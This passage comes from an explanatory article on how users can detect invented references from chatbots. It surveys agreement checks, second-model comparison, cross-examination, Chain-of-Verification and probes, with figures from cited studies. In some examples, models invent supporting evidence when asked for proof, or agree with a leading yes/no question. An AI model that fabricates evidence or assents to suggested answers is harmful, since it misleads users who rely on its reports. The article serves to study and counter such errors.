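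0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0024 ≈ 0.10

After 20 repeats the figure is still 0.10. Five sessions had already removed nearly all the errors that vary from session to session. The extra sessions remove the rest, but not the errors that repeat every time. The answers to any one question are still independent, but the assumption that every wrong answer has the same 0.3 chance of recurring is false.

How much this matters depends on the share of errors that are fixed. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and 20 are wrong, and assume for simplicity that the model always repeats its right answers. If no errors are fixed, an answer that stays the same through five repeats has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being wrong. If a tenth are fixed, two wrong answers remain alongside the 80 right ones, and the chance is about 1 in 40. If half are fixed, ten remain, and the chance is 1 in 9. That is still better than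 the original 1 in 5, but a much smaller improvement than five matching answers might suggest.

Farquhar and colleagues knew of this limit and designed their method to detect "confabulations", which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein mutation and sometimes a different one. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024).

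### How often the same error comes back

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted self-consistent errors in nine open models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. An error was self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors.

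Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy on four models. When the wrong answers varied, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. When they were self-consistent, it was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse. This follows almost from the definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy near zero, while some right answers vary a little and so look more suspicious. They also tried a form of claim review, in which the model was shown the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true. On these self-consistent errors, its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.75. Claim review can therefore catch some errors that the agreement check misses, though not reliably.

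A model can consistently repeat a misconception that many websites share, but it can also come to repeat pure inventions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models, which had been through pretraining only, with versions that their developers had trained further to act as chatbots. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and answered about 22,000 factual questions. The chatbot versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 as the base models did.

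Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each of these questions, and in 68.4% of cases the chatbot versions kept giving the same wrong name. Confident errors were most common for moderately obscure subjects, those with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. In the tern question, the name Halvorsen could therefore come back in every session even if no website mentions it, because further training can turn one arbitrary guess into the model's standard answer.

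The 68.4% is a share of confident errors only, and these made up about 5% to 16% of the chatbot versions' mistakes, depending on the model. If 68.4% of confident errors repeat, they account for roughly 3% to 11% of all mistakes. The "one in ten" in the calculation above falls within that range. The true share may be higher, since less confident errors can also repeat.

Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for chatbot versions. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found, because they also used chatbot versions. The two results would be consistent if the 0.51 covers only confident answers, which the accompanying sampling experiment studied. Some of the difference may also come from temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Huang and colleagues used 0.7 and Farquhar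 and colleagues used 1, and a lower temperature makes repetition more likely whether or not the answer is right. Ordinary chatbot apps rarely let users see or change the temperature.

A larger model shows a similar pattern. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, collected by 53 people on a graduate course with 50 samples per question. The table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. "High agreement" means at least 80% of the samples chose the same option.

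| Model | Majority answer wrong, all questions | Questions with high agreement | Majority answer wrong, high agreement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

The full GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed most often, but keeping only its high-agreement answers reduced the error rate just from 52% to 48%. For the mini model reasoning step by step, the same filter cut the error rate by a third, from 42% to 28%. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, even though they had written their own prompts.

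Multiple choice exaggerates agreement because there are only three wrong options, and Ding found that some of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions. GPT-4.1 is also an older model without a separate reasoning stage, and current leading models do far better on GPQA, so the 48% shouldn't be applied to them. Ding's smaller test of three newer Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, did find the same overconfidence in the strongest one, but he describes it as exploratory.

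Studies disagree on whether the check gets worse as models improve. Farquhar and colleagues found that its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but those models date from 2023, and the tests that found a decline used later ones. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) make the general point in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness".

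### Changing the wording

Asking a question repeatedly in the same words can miss errors that depend on the wording. When Zhang, Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT, "Is 3691 a prime number?", it repeatedly said no, claiming that 3691 was divisible by 7 and 13 or by 7 and 19. When they asked, "Is the number 3691 prime?", it correctly said yes.

Their method, SAC3, therefore has a model write ten rephrasings of the question. It discards any that change the meaning, collects an answer to each of the rest, and counts how many conflict with the original answer. The researchers also put the questions to a second model. The table gives AUROCs for GPT-3.5's answers on two sets of 250 general-knowledge questions and answers that the researchers labelled by hand.

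| Check | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording, same model | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Rephrased, same model | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Rephrased, second model (Guanaco-33B) | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Rephrased, both models combined | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Rephrasing raised the AUROC by about 0.07 on both sets. The improvement was much larger on questions about prime numbers and senators, from 0.66 and 0.56 to over 0.99, but those sets overstate the method's benefit. All questions of one kind have the same right answer, a design that follows Zhang, Press and colleagues, so a model that gave the same answer to every rephrasing could score perfectly without any information about the numbers or senators.

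Rephrasing the question does little to make up for a gap in the training data. If a model usually guesses Halvorsen when asked about terns and road noise, it may well give the same name when asked "Who was the first to study the effect of traffic noise on tern nesting?"

### Asking another company's model

A second model has different weights, so it may not share the errors that the first model repeats every time it is asked. Asking a second model helps less if the two models often make the same mistakes.

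In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They compared every pair of models, using answers collected by two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

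Models from different companies also shared errors, though fewer than models from the same company. On Helm, sharing a company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement on errors, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more. The best models, which users would most like to check against each other, therefore tend to agree most on their errors. This might be partly because models learn from much of the same text. It may also be partly an artefact, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, and if the answer key contains mistakes, two accurate models will both be marked wrong for giving the same right answer.

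Tan and colleagues report a much lower figure. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

These results measure different things. Kim and colleagues considered only cases in which both models were wrong, and the models chose from a list with few wrong options. Tan and colleagues started from cases in which one model was wrong, so the second could be right or wrong in some other way, and the models wrote their own answers. Their setup is closer to the situation of a user checking a reference. But the 9.6% comes from a single pair of older models, and it counts an error as shared only if the second model repeats it in every sample. A user who asks the second model once could see a match more often. Newer and more accurate models may also share errors more often. In Ding's exploratory test,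 GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict, although this was clear only for the smaller models.

Suppose the second model repeats one in ten of the first model's fixed errors. In the earlier example, 82 of 100 answers stayed the same through five repeats, and two of those were wrong. Five more sessions with the first model would leave both errors in place. Asking the second model each question once would leave 0.2 wrong answers on average, which makes it a far better use of the user's time.

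The second model also makes mistakes. If it wrongly answers 8 of the 80 questions that the first model got right, the user will see about ten disagreements, and only two of them will involve an error by the first model. A disagreement is therefore a reason to check further, but it doesn't show which model is right.

The results for SAC3 show how much the choice of second model matters. On HotpotQA, where Guanaco did better than GPT-3.5, adding Guanaco raised the AUROC from 0.813 to as much as 0.880. On NQ-open, where GPT-3.5 was competitive, using Guanaco's answers alone lowered the AUROC, and combining the two gave no improvement. In one test on wrong answers to the senator questions, rephrasing alone caught 97% of the errors, Guanaco alone caught 46% because it often declined to answer, and the combination caught 86%. A model with little information about a subject can't help much as a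 check, even if it comes from another company. GPT-3.5 and Guanaco are long out of date, so the size of these effects may be different for current chatbots.

It also matters when the second model is consulted. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) proposes a cheaper, two-stage procedure. Software samples several answers from the first model, passes the answer if they agree closely, flags it if they differ widely, and consults the second model only for cases in between. But if the first model repeats the same error every time, the error passes without a check by the second model. Someone worried about such errors should instead consult the second model when the first keeps giving the same answer.

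Researchers can get more out of a second model than a chatbot user can, because they can measure its probabilities and internal activity. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the first model's exact answer, which doesn't require the second model to write anything. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on the second model's internal activity as it read the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a classifier that used only Qwen's own activity had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding activity from Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.88, and using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model instead raised it to 0.85, which suggests that a second model can help even if it is weaker overall.

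### Running the check by hand

Around five fresh sessions are enough. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by Farquhar's research group, OATML, recommends about five samples, and Manakul and colleagues gained little by going from four to 20. Rewording the question in two or three of the sessions doesn't require any more sessions and may expose errors that depend on the phrasing.

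The user should compare the details that matter, such as the name of a study's author. Five answers might all describe a study of traffic noise and shorebirds but name five different authors. They agree only on the topic, so they don't support the reference. The user should also count refusals separately. If the model names Halvorsen as the author in two sessions and says in the other three that it knows of no such study, the two matching answers shouldn't count as agreement.

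When a question has several good answers, a model's repeated answers can differ without any of them being wrong. Asked to "name a study of road noise and terns", it could name a different real article each time. The check works best when only one answer can be right, as with "Who wrote this article?" or "In what year did it appear?"

The second company's chatbot should get the original question without the first chatbot's answer. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it marks wrong answers as right if it would have made the same mistake, so it overestimates weaker models. If the second chatbot searches the web, a matching answer may come from a page it found, so the user should open that page instead of counting the match as another vote.

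## Cross-examination and indirect questions

Cross-examination asks different questions about one claim, whereas an agreement check repeats the same question. The questions are chosen so that the answers would contradict the claim if it were false. For example, a user who doubts that Halvorsen's article appeared in the *Journal of Shoreline Ecology* in 2011 could ask when that journal began. If the chatbot answers "2015", that answer or the original claim must be wrong.

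The method relies on true statements being consistent with each other. If Halvorsen's article existed, she would have an employer, co-authors and other papers, and the journal would have a publisher and a first issue. Different people would have written about these things, and their texts would mostly agree because they describe the same facts. A model trained on those texts can give consistent answers to separate questions. If the model invented the article, nothing in its training data makes the answers consistent. It guesses each one, and the guesses will agree only by luck, or because the question or the context suggests the answer.

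A contradiction between answers proves that at least one is false, but not which one. Consistent answers support the claim only if an invented claim would probably have produced contradictory ones.

### An examiner and an examinee

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, automated the method by giving two language models the roles of a lawyer and a witness. The same model can play both roles under different instructions. The examination has three stages:

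1. *Setup.* The examiner receives the claim and writes questions to test it. The examinee, which made the claim, answers them.
2. *Follow-up questions.* The examiner reads the answers and may ask more questions, for up to five turns.
3. *Verdict.* The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect.

In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, whether Hera is linked with marriage and whether other gods are. The examinee names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and describes Hera as Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. After a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the examiner rejects the original claim.

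The decisive question in this example just repeats the original one. An example in the later, published version asks about related facts instead. To check the claim that Augustus was the first Roman emperor with a beard, the examiner asks whether emperors commonly wore beards and whether any portrait shows Augustus with one. The examinee answers no to both.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. They compared it with asking the model, directly after its claim, whether it was sure. The table gives the results with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in both roles.

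| Dataset | "Are you sure?": recall | "Are you sure?": precision | Cross-examination: recall | Cross-examination: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 25.2% | 82.3% | 70.7% | 85.1% |
| TriviaQA | 17.9% | 79.9% | 71.6% | 82.8% |
| Natural Questions | 29.1% | 85.2% | 74.9% | 74.5% |
| PopQA | 35.7% | 78.4% | 77.1% | 83.6% |

Recall and precision are safer to use than the published F1 scores. For example, the F1 for "are you sure?" on PopQA is published as 63.9, but the precision and recall in the same row give an F1 of 49.1.

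When ChatGPT was asked if it was sure of a claim, the claims it expressed doubt about were usually wrong, but it confirmed most of its errors. On TriviaQA, 22.8% of its claims were wrong. Asking if it was sure hardly helped, since 19.7% of the claims it confirmed were still wrong, compared with 8.1% of those that survived cross-examination. On the harder PopQA, ChatGPT got 54.4% of the questions wrong, and a quarter of the claims that survived cross-examination were false.

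Taking the majority verdict of three examinations raised recall to between 76% and 84%. The follow-up questions contributed less, since removing them from a single ChatGPT examination lowered recall by only two to four percentage points. Cohen and colleagues report a larger loss for GPT-3, but they compare the version without follow-ups to the majority verdict of three examinations, which may account for much of the difference.

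### What the experiment leaves open

Cross-examination differs from "are you sure?" both in the number of questions and in whose claim is being judged. ChatGPT answers "are you sure?" about a claim that the context marks as its own, whereas the examiner receives the claim as somebody else's and is therefore free of consistency pressure. Cohen and colleagues did not test an examiner that gave a verdict without asking anything, which would amount to claim review in a fresh session. They also note that further analysis is needed to establish whether the examiner really uses the answers in its verdict. The experiment therefore shows that the whole procedure works better than "are you sure?", but not how much of the gain comes from exposing contradictions.

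When the examiner did not declare a claim either correct or incorrect, the researchers counted the claim as rejected. With ChatGPT in both roles, this happened for 14.8% of claims. Based on the published averages, the examiner rejected about a third of all claims, so up to nearly half of its rejections may have come from this rule. Precision stayed fairly high, which suggests that an unclear verdict was itself a sign that the claim was false.

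The examinee, unlike the examiner, was under consistency pressure, because its context included the claim and it was instructed to answer questions "regarding your claim". Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that in about 80% of the cases where a false claim went undetected, the examinee had answered the examiner's questions incorrectly. They suggest that the model may hold a large set of false beliefs that are consistent with each other.

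In one such case, ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (corners). It has six. Under questioning, ChatGPT gave it eight faces and 12 edges, which is correct, and repeated that it has eight vertices, with three edges meeting at each. The examiner accepted the claim. Yet the answers do contradict each other. For any such solid, Euler's formula requires

vertices − edges + faces = 2

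and ChatGPT's figures give 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. The questions had produced enough information to expose the error, but the examiner missed it.

The examiner can also reject a true claim. GPT-3 correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003, but when asked which club he joined that year, it answered Sporting CP, his previous club. The examiner asked for proof, GPT-3 replied that Sporting had released official documents confirming the transfer, and the examiner then rejected the original claim. The examiner asked for evidence in about 30% of the examinations, but a model without access to outside sources can invent evidence as easily as it can invent a claim.

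Cohen and colleagues also prompted the models to give false answers, and ChatGPT as examiner rejected 84% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. Some were absurd, such as the claim that Fontenay is in Antarctica. A model that can give a wrong answer on request can often give the right one too, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the method catches answers a model makes up because its training data lacks the right one.

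### Hiding the draft from the check

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether seeing the earlier answer spoils the check. Their method has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would verify the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft in the light of the answers.

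Their main example begins with a request for politicians born in New York. ChatGPT's draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The verification questions take the form "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", and the answers are Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. The revised list keeps Trump and drops the other two.

Clinton was a senator for New York and Bloomberg was mayor of New York City, so both are strongly associated with New York politics. That association can put them on the list even though the model can state their birthplaces correctly. The narrower question brings out a fact the model failed to use when it wrote the list.

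The researchers ran step 3 in three ways. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered the questions in a single pass, with the draft in its context. In the two-step version, it answered all the questions in a new context that did not contain the draft. In the factored version, it answered each question in its own context. The table shows what share of the names or facts in the final answers were correct for Llama 65B, an open model from early 2023.

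| Version | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without checking | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |

Checking helped even when the draft was visible, and helped more when it was hidden. Giving each question its own context didn't consistently improve the results further. The two sets of lists contain only 56 and 55 questions, so the difference between 36% and 32% doesn't show that either version is better.

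The higher percentages came mainly from deleting names. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. That loss may be acceptable to someone removing doubtful references from a bibliography, but a user checking a single reference needs to know whether that one is real.

In the biographies, the loss was smaller when the model, before revising, compared each fact in the draft with the answer to its verification question and marked it as consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent. This raised the share of correct facts to 71.4%. The average biography went from 16.6 facts to 12.3, which works out to roughly half as many wrong facts and almost as many right ones. The instructions for the comparison described the new answers as coming "from another source", which may have made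 the model more likely to accept them over its draft.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that about 17% of the names in Llama's original lists were correct, while Llama answered about 70% of the verification questions correctly. The tasks differ, since it is easier to say where a named person was born than to think of people born in a given city, but the gap still explains why the method can work. However, about 30% of the verification answers were wrong, and each of those could remove a correct name or confirm a false one.

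### Asking who wrote it

References suit indirect questions because each one links a title to an author, a journal and a year. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of testing a title. The direct test asks the model whether the reference exists, which is a form of claim review. The indirect test asks the model, in several sessions that share no context, who wrote the work, and measures how far the lists of authors agree. This is an agreement check on a detail of the claim instead of on the original question.

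The researchers borrowed the idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what a suspect was holding, because "Was he holding a gun?" suggests an answer. A model can answer "yes" in every session when asked whether an invented title exists, but to pass the indirect test it has to name the same authors each time.

Each model wrote five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, or 1,000 in all. The researchers searched Bing for each exact title and counted it as invented if the search found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the Bing labels on at least 99. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and ChatGPT invented 59.6%.

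For the direct test, the researchers tried three wordings, with ten answers to each, and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. For the indirect test, they asked for the reference's authors three times and had the model estimate the overlap between each pair of lists. If the model's output stated it couldn't find the reference, they set the overlap to zero.

For GPT-4, the best direct wording and the indirect question performed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.887 and 0.878. The indirect question worked better for ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 70B. Neither approach worked well for the smallest Llama models. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best AUROC for every model tested.

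Combining direct and indirect questions probably helps because they fail on different titles. Direct questions often miss invented titles that sound likely, such as "A Survey on X", while indirect questions miss those that resemble a famous work. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. It also invented *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, and in two of three sessions it named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*.

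### Tests on newer models

All three experiments used models released in 2023 or earlier, so their figures shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. In a less encouraging recent test, *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tried Chain-of-Verification on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They asked for chemical facts such as a compound's molecular formula, crystal structure or formation energy (the energy change when the compound forms from its elements). Chain-of-Verification produced no real improvement on any of these.

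A simpler request to criticise and revise the answer did no better. It changed the error rates for formulas and crystal structures by at most one percentage point. For formation energy, it raised the error rate from 31% to 38%, because the models corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong.

The models could usually correct their answers when given the missing fact, which questions alone did not supply. When software detected an error and gave the model the correct value from a database, the model fixed its answer in 80% to 97% of cases, depending on the type of fact.

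The obscurity of some compounds explains much of this. Without any checking, the error rate for formulas was 0% for well-known compounds and 58% for the most recently catalogued ones. Chain-of-Verification worked for the New York politicians because ChatGPT could give Clinton's birthplace when asked, but it can't help in the same way if the model has never learned a compound's formula. Current reasoning models may also check their drafts before answering, so the remaining errors could be ones that further questions don't catch. Polat and colleagues did not test that explanation. Some of their models also had little room to improve. GPT-5.5, for example, got only 1% of the formulas wrong before any checking.

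Cross-examination also depends on somebody noticing the contradiction. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by giving each an image and a flawed chain of reasoning about it, then asking whether there was an error and of what type. The models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions, 50% to 88% of invented details and 30% to 68% of omissions. They could check these planted errors against an image, so errors in an obscure reference should be harder to catch. A model acting as judge can therefore miss even a clear contradiction, as one did with the octahedron. A user with only a few answers is better off comparing them personally.

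*Cross-Examiner* (2025) makes this comparison more systematic. Its software breaks a model's explanation into short statements of the form "subject, relation, object". It then writes yes/no questions, along with the answers that would be consistent with the explanation, and compares the model's actual answers with them. This measures only consistency, and a consistent explanation can be false. A user can still write down the expected answer before asking a question, which makes a mismatch harder to explain away.

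### What makes a question useful

A question is useful if a sound claim and an invented one would probably lead to different answers. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer fits | sound) / P(answer fits | invented)

If the answer clashes with the claim, the rule uses one minus each probability. The table applies the rule to four cases, each starting from a 50% chance that the reference is sound. The probabilities in the second and third columns are made up for illustration.

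| Question | Fits if sound | Fits if invented | Chance it is sound after a fit | Chance it is sound after a clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What language is the article in? | 99% | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| Who wrote it? (famous article) | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| Who wrote it? (obscure article) | 15% | 5% | 75% | 47% |
| Who wrote it? (title suggests an author) | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |

Asking about the language is useless because anyone would guess English. A good question has many plausible answers, only one of which fits the claim, so "In what year did the journal begin?" is better than "Is it a scientific journal?"

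The question should also draw on knowledge that the model could have learned separately from the claim. Rewording "How many vertices does an octahedron have?" will probably produce the same error again, but asking for the numbers of faces and edges gives the user a way to check the answer. Cohen and colleagues found questions about the consequences of a claim in 87.5% of the ChatGPT examinations that correctly exposed an error. This is only weak evidence that such questions help, because they read a small sample and did not report how common the questions were when the examination failed.

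Finally, the question should not reveal the answer that would confirm the claim. In an example from Dhuliawala and colleagues, ChatGPT correctly answered that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Washington, but when asked whether he was born in Boston, it said yes and then named the Washington hospital where he was born. In their test of the factored version on Wikipedia categories, 22% of the names were correct with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. The difference is small and the test had 55 questions, but the result is consistent with the example.

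If a yes/no question is unavoidable, the user can word it so that "yes" would contradict the claim. For an article supposedly published in 2011, "Did the journal begin after 2012?" is safer than "Did the journal exist in 2011?" A model that simply agrees will then raise a false alarm. The user may lose some time checking it, but that is better than false reassurance, which may leave an invented reference in their thesis.

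### Claims that are hard to cross-examine

A coherent invention can pass cross-examination because its parts suggest one another. GPT-4 could name Hillier and Lieberman without any record of the invented operations research book, because the title pointed to them. Asking about their field or their other books would have produced further answers that were correct and consistent, but it wouldn't have tested whether this book exists. It would be better to ask about something the title doesn't suggest, such as the number of chapters or the subject of the last one. Even then, the model might answer from the real book with the similar title.

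The context can also help the model keep an invention coherent. If the user asks in the original conversation where Halvorsen worked, how many nests she counted and what she found, the model can choose each answer to fit the previous ones, so the added detail is not further evidence that the story is true.

Conversely, a true but obscure fact can look invented. Agrawal and colleagues note that a model may be able to produce or recognise a real title but not name its authors. Its answers about the authors then differ between sessions, just as they would for an invented paper. In the third case in the table, a clash lowers the chance that the reference is sound only from 50% to 47%. A clash over an obscure detail is therefore a reason to check another source, but not a good reason to delete the reference.

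Many texts may repeat a widely believed error, such as Agrawal and colleagues' example that people use only 10% of their brains. A model that learned this claim in training might repeat it in every session. Cross-examination might expose the error, because the claim conflicts with other things the model has probably learned. The user could ask which parts of a healthy brain have no function, or whether damage to most of it would be harmless. This myth is so well known that a current chatbot will probably reject it without cross-examination. The method is less promising for a wrong date that hundreds of websites have copied, especially if they have also used it to work out people's ages and the order of events. The model's answers about those related facts will then agree with the wrong date.

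### Cross-examining the tern reference

The reference makes several claims that the user can test separately. The title is the most specific, so the first question in a fresh session could be:

> Who wrote the article "Traffic Noise and Nest Choice in Coastal Terns"? If you don't know of it, say so.

This question gives the title but not the author. The user can ask it in three sessions and write down each answer. "Halvorsen" in all three would be some evidence that the reference is real, particularly if no well-known tern researcher has that name. It wouldn't be proof, because Huang and colleagues found that further training can turn one guess into a model's standard answer. "Halvorsen" in one session, "Lindqvist" in another and "I don't know of it" in the third would be evidence against the reference, though weak evidence if the article is likely to be obscure.

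The journal is a better target. A real journal publishes many articles, and every citation of one repeats its name, so a model should have seen the journal far more often than any single article in it. A suitable question is:

> When did the *Journal of Shoreline Ecology* begin, and who publishes it? If you don't know of such a journal, say so.

If the model doesn't know of the journal, or gives a different starting year each time, that is stronger evidence against the reference than the same result for the article would be. If the starting year it gives is always later than 2011, that directly contradicts the reference. The question about the journal needs its own fresh session.

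The user can also return to the original conversation and ask for Halvorsen's first name, her university and the place where she studied the terns. The model will probably give answers that fit its earlier claim, so they don't confirm it by themselves, but they give the user more details to test. The user can then open a fresh session and ask where the study with that title took place. If the model invented the article, each detail is another guess that it may fail to repeat. It may also fail to repeat details of a real but obscure article, so these questions separate the two cases less well than the journal question does.

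"Can you prove that this article exists?" is a poor question in any session because the model may reply with an invented identifier or web address, much as GPT-3 produced official documents for Ronaldo's transfer. An identifier helps only if the user looks it up. Agrawal and colleagues point out that checking a publication index detects invented references more accurately than questioning a model does. Searching the index for the title also takes less time than opening a third session.

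## Whether the model holds any information about having invented something

When a user asks in what year a journal began, the model serves as a source on journals. "Did you make this up?" uses it as a source on itself. The idea is appealing because the model wrote the reference, so it should know whether it invented it. That argument needs four premises:

1. Inventing a claim leaves a trace in the model's internal activity that recalling a fact does not.
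2. The trace is still available when the user asks.
3. The reply depends on the trace.
4. The reply reports the trace truthfully.

If any of these four conditions fails, the reply may still be right. A model can infer from the text alone that a very specific reference on an obscure subject is probably invented, but a different model could infer the same thing. All four conditions must hold for the model that wrote the claim to provide information that another model couldn't.

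The evidence for the first premise is good when the model has learned little about the subject and poor when it has learned a lot. Models can also use some of their earlier internal states when they answer questions about their output, but no experiment described here shows a model using such a state to tell an invented fact from a recalled one.

### Traces of missing knowledge

Early support came from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which trained models to estimate whether they knew the answer to a question. The estimate came from an extra component attached to the model, not from its written reply. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) looked for uncertainty in the written replies of 20 models and found some ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge, though humans were considerably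 better at it. Neither result shows that a model holds information about having invented an answer. A model could signal doubt just because the wording of a question makes it look hard, as with a question about a remote village.

Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that other researchers have identified internal circuits that help a model distinguish names it has learned about from names it hasn't. This is a promising kind of trace, but it concerns the name rather than the claim made about it. The surname Halvorsen may appear thousands of times in a model's training data without ever being linked to terns.

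Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined the difference between a familiar subject and a true claim. They gave two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". They then blocked each model from using the person's name when it chose the next word, and measured how far its probabilities shifted. They called a wrong answer "associated" if its shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

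"Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is an associated error because the training data often links Obama with Chicago. If the model says Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, the error is unassociated because her name hardly influenced the answer. About 84% of LLaMA's errors were unassociated.

Cheang and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity, to separate wrong answers from right ones. The table gives AUROCs on LLaMA for the probes and two simpler signals.

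| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the final token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activity mainly shows whether the model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. This is a bigger problem for asking "is this true?" than for asking "did you make this up?", because the second question is about where the claim came from. Unassociated errors are the closest to pure invention, and the probes detect them well. Associated errors fall between invention and recall, since the training data links Obama with Chicago but doesn't support the claim that he was born there.

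Popularity, in the last row of the table, is a subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. This number comes from outside the model, but it detects unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be how obscure the subject is, which a user asking about terns and road noise already knows.

Associated errors are more common for famous subjects. Among the least-viewed subjects, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. Among the most-viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%, so nearly three in ten errors were associated ones, which the probes mostly miss. Halvorsen is probably an unassociated guess. Hillier and Lieberman, whom GPT-4 credited with an invented book on operations research, are more like the associated error of Obama and Chicago. If so, the most plausible inventions are the hardest for the probes to detect.

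Cheang and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to act on the difference. They trained LLaMA to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to others. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The training therefore did not separate associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead helped little, since the model then declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

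These results come from small models that completed single sentences. Cheang and colleagues did not ask the models about their answers, so the table shows what a researcher can read from the models' activity, not what a model would report.

### Probes on a model's own mistakes

High scores for probes often depend on easy test material. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the work on two small, old models in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). The best probes classified about 83% of the statements correctly for Llama 2-7b and 71% for OPT-6.7b. When asked in words whether a statement was true, the models were right at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Their internal activity therefore contained information that their answers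 didn't express, which is a reason to be cautious about the third premise.

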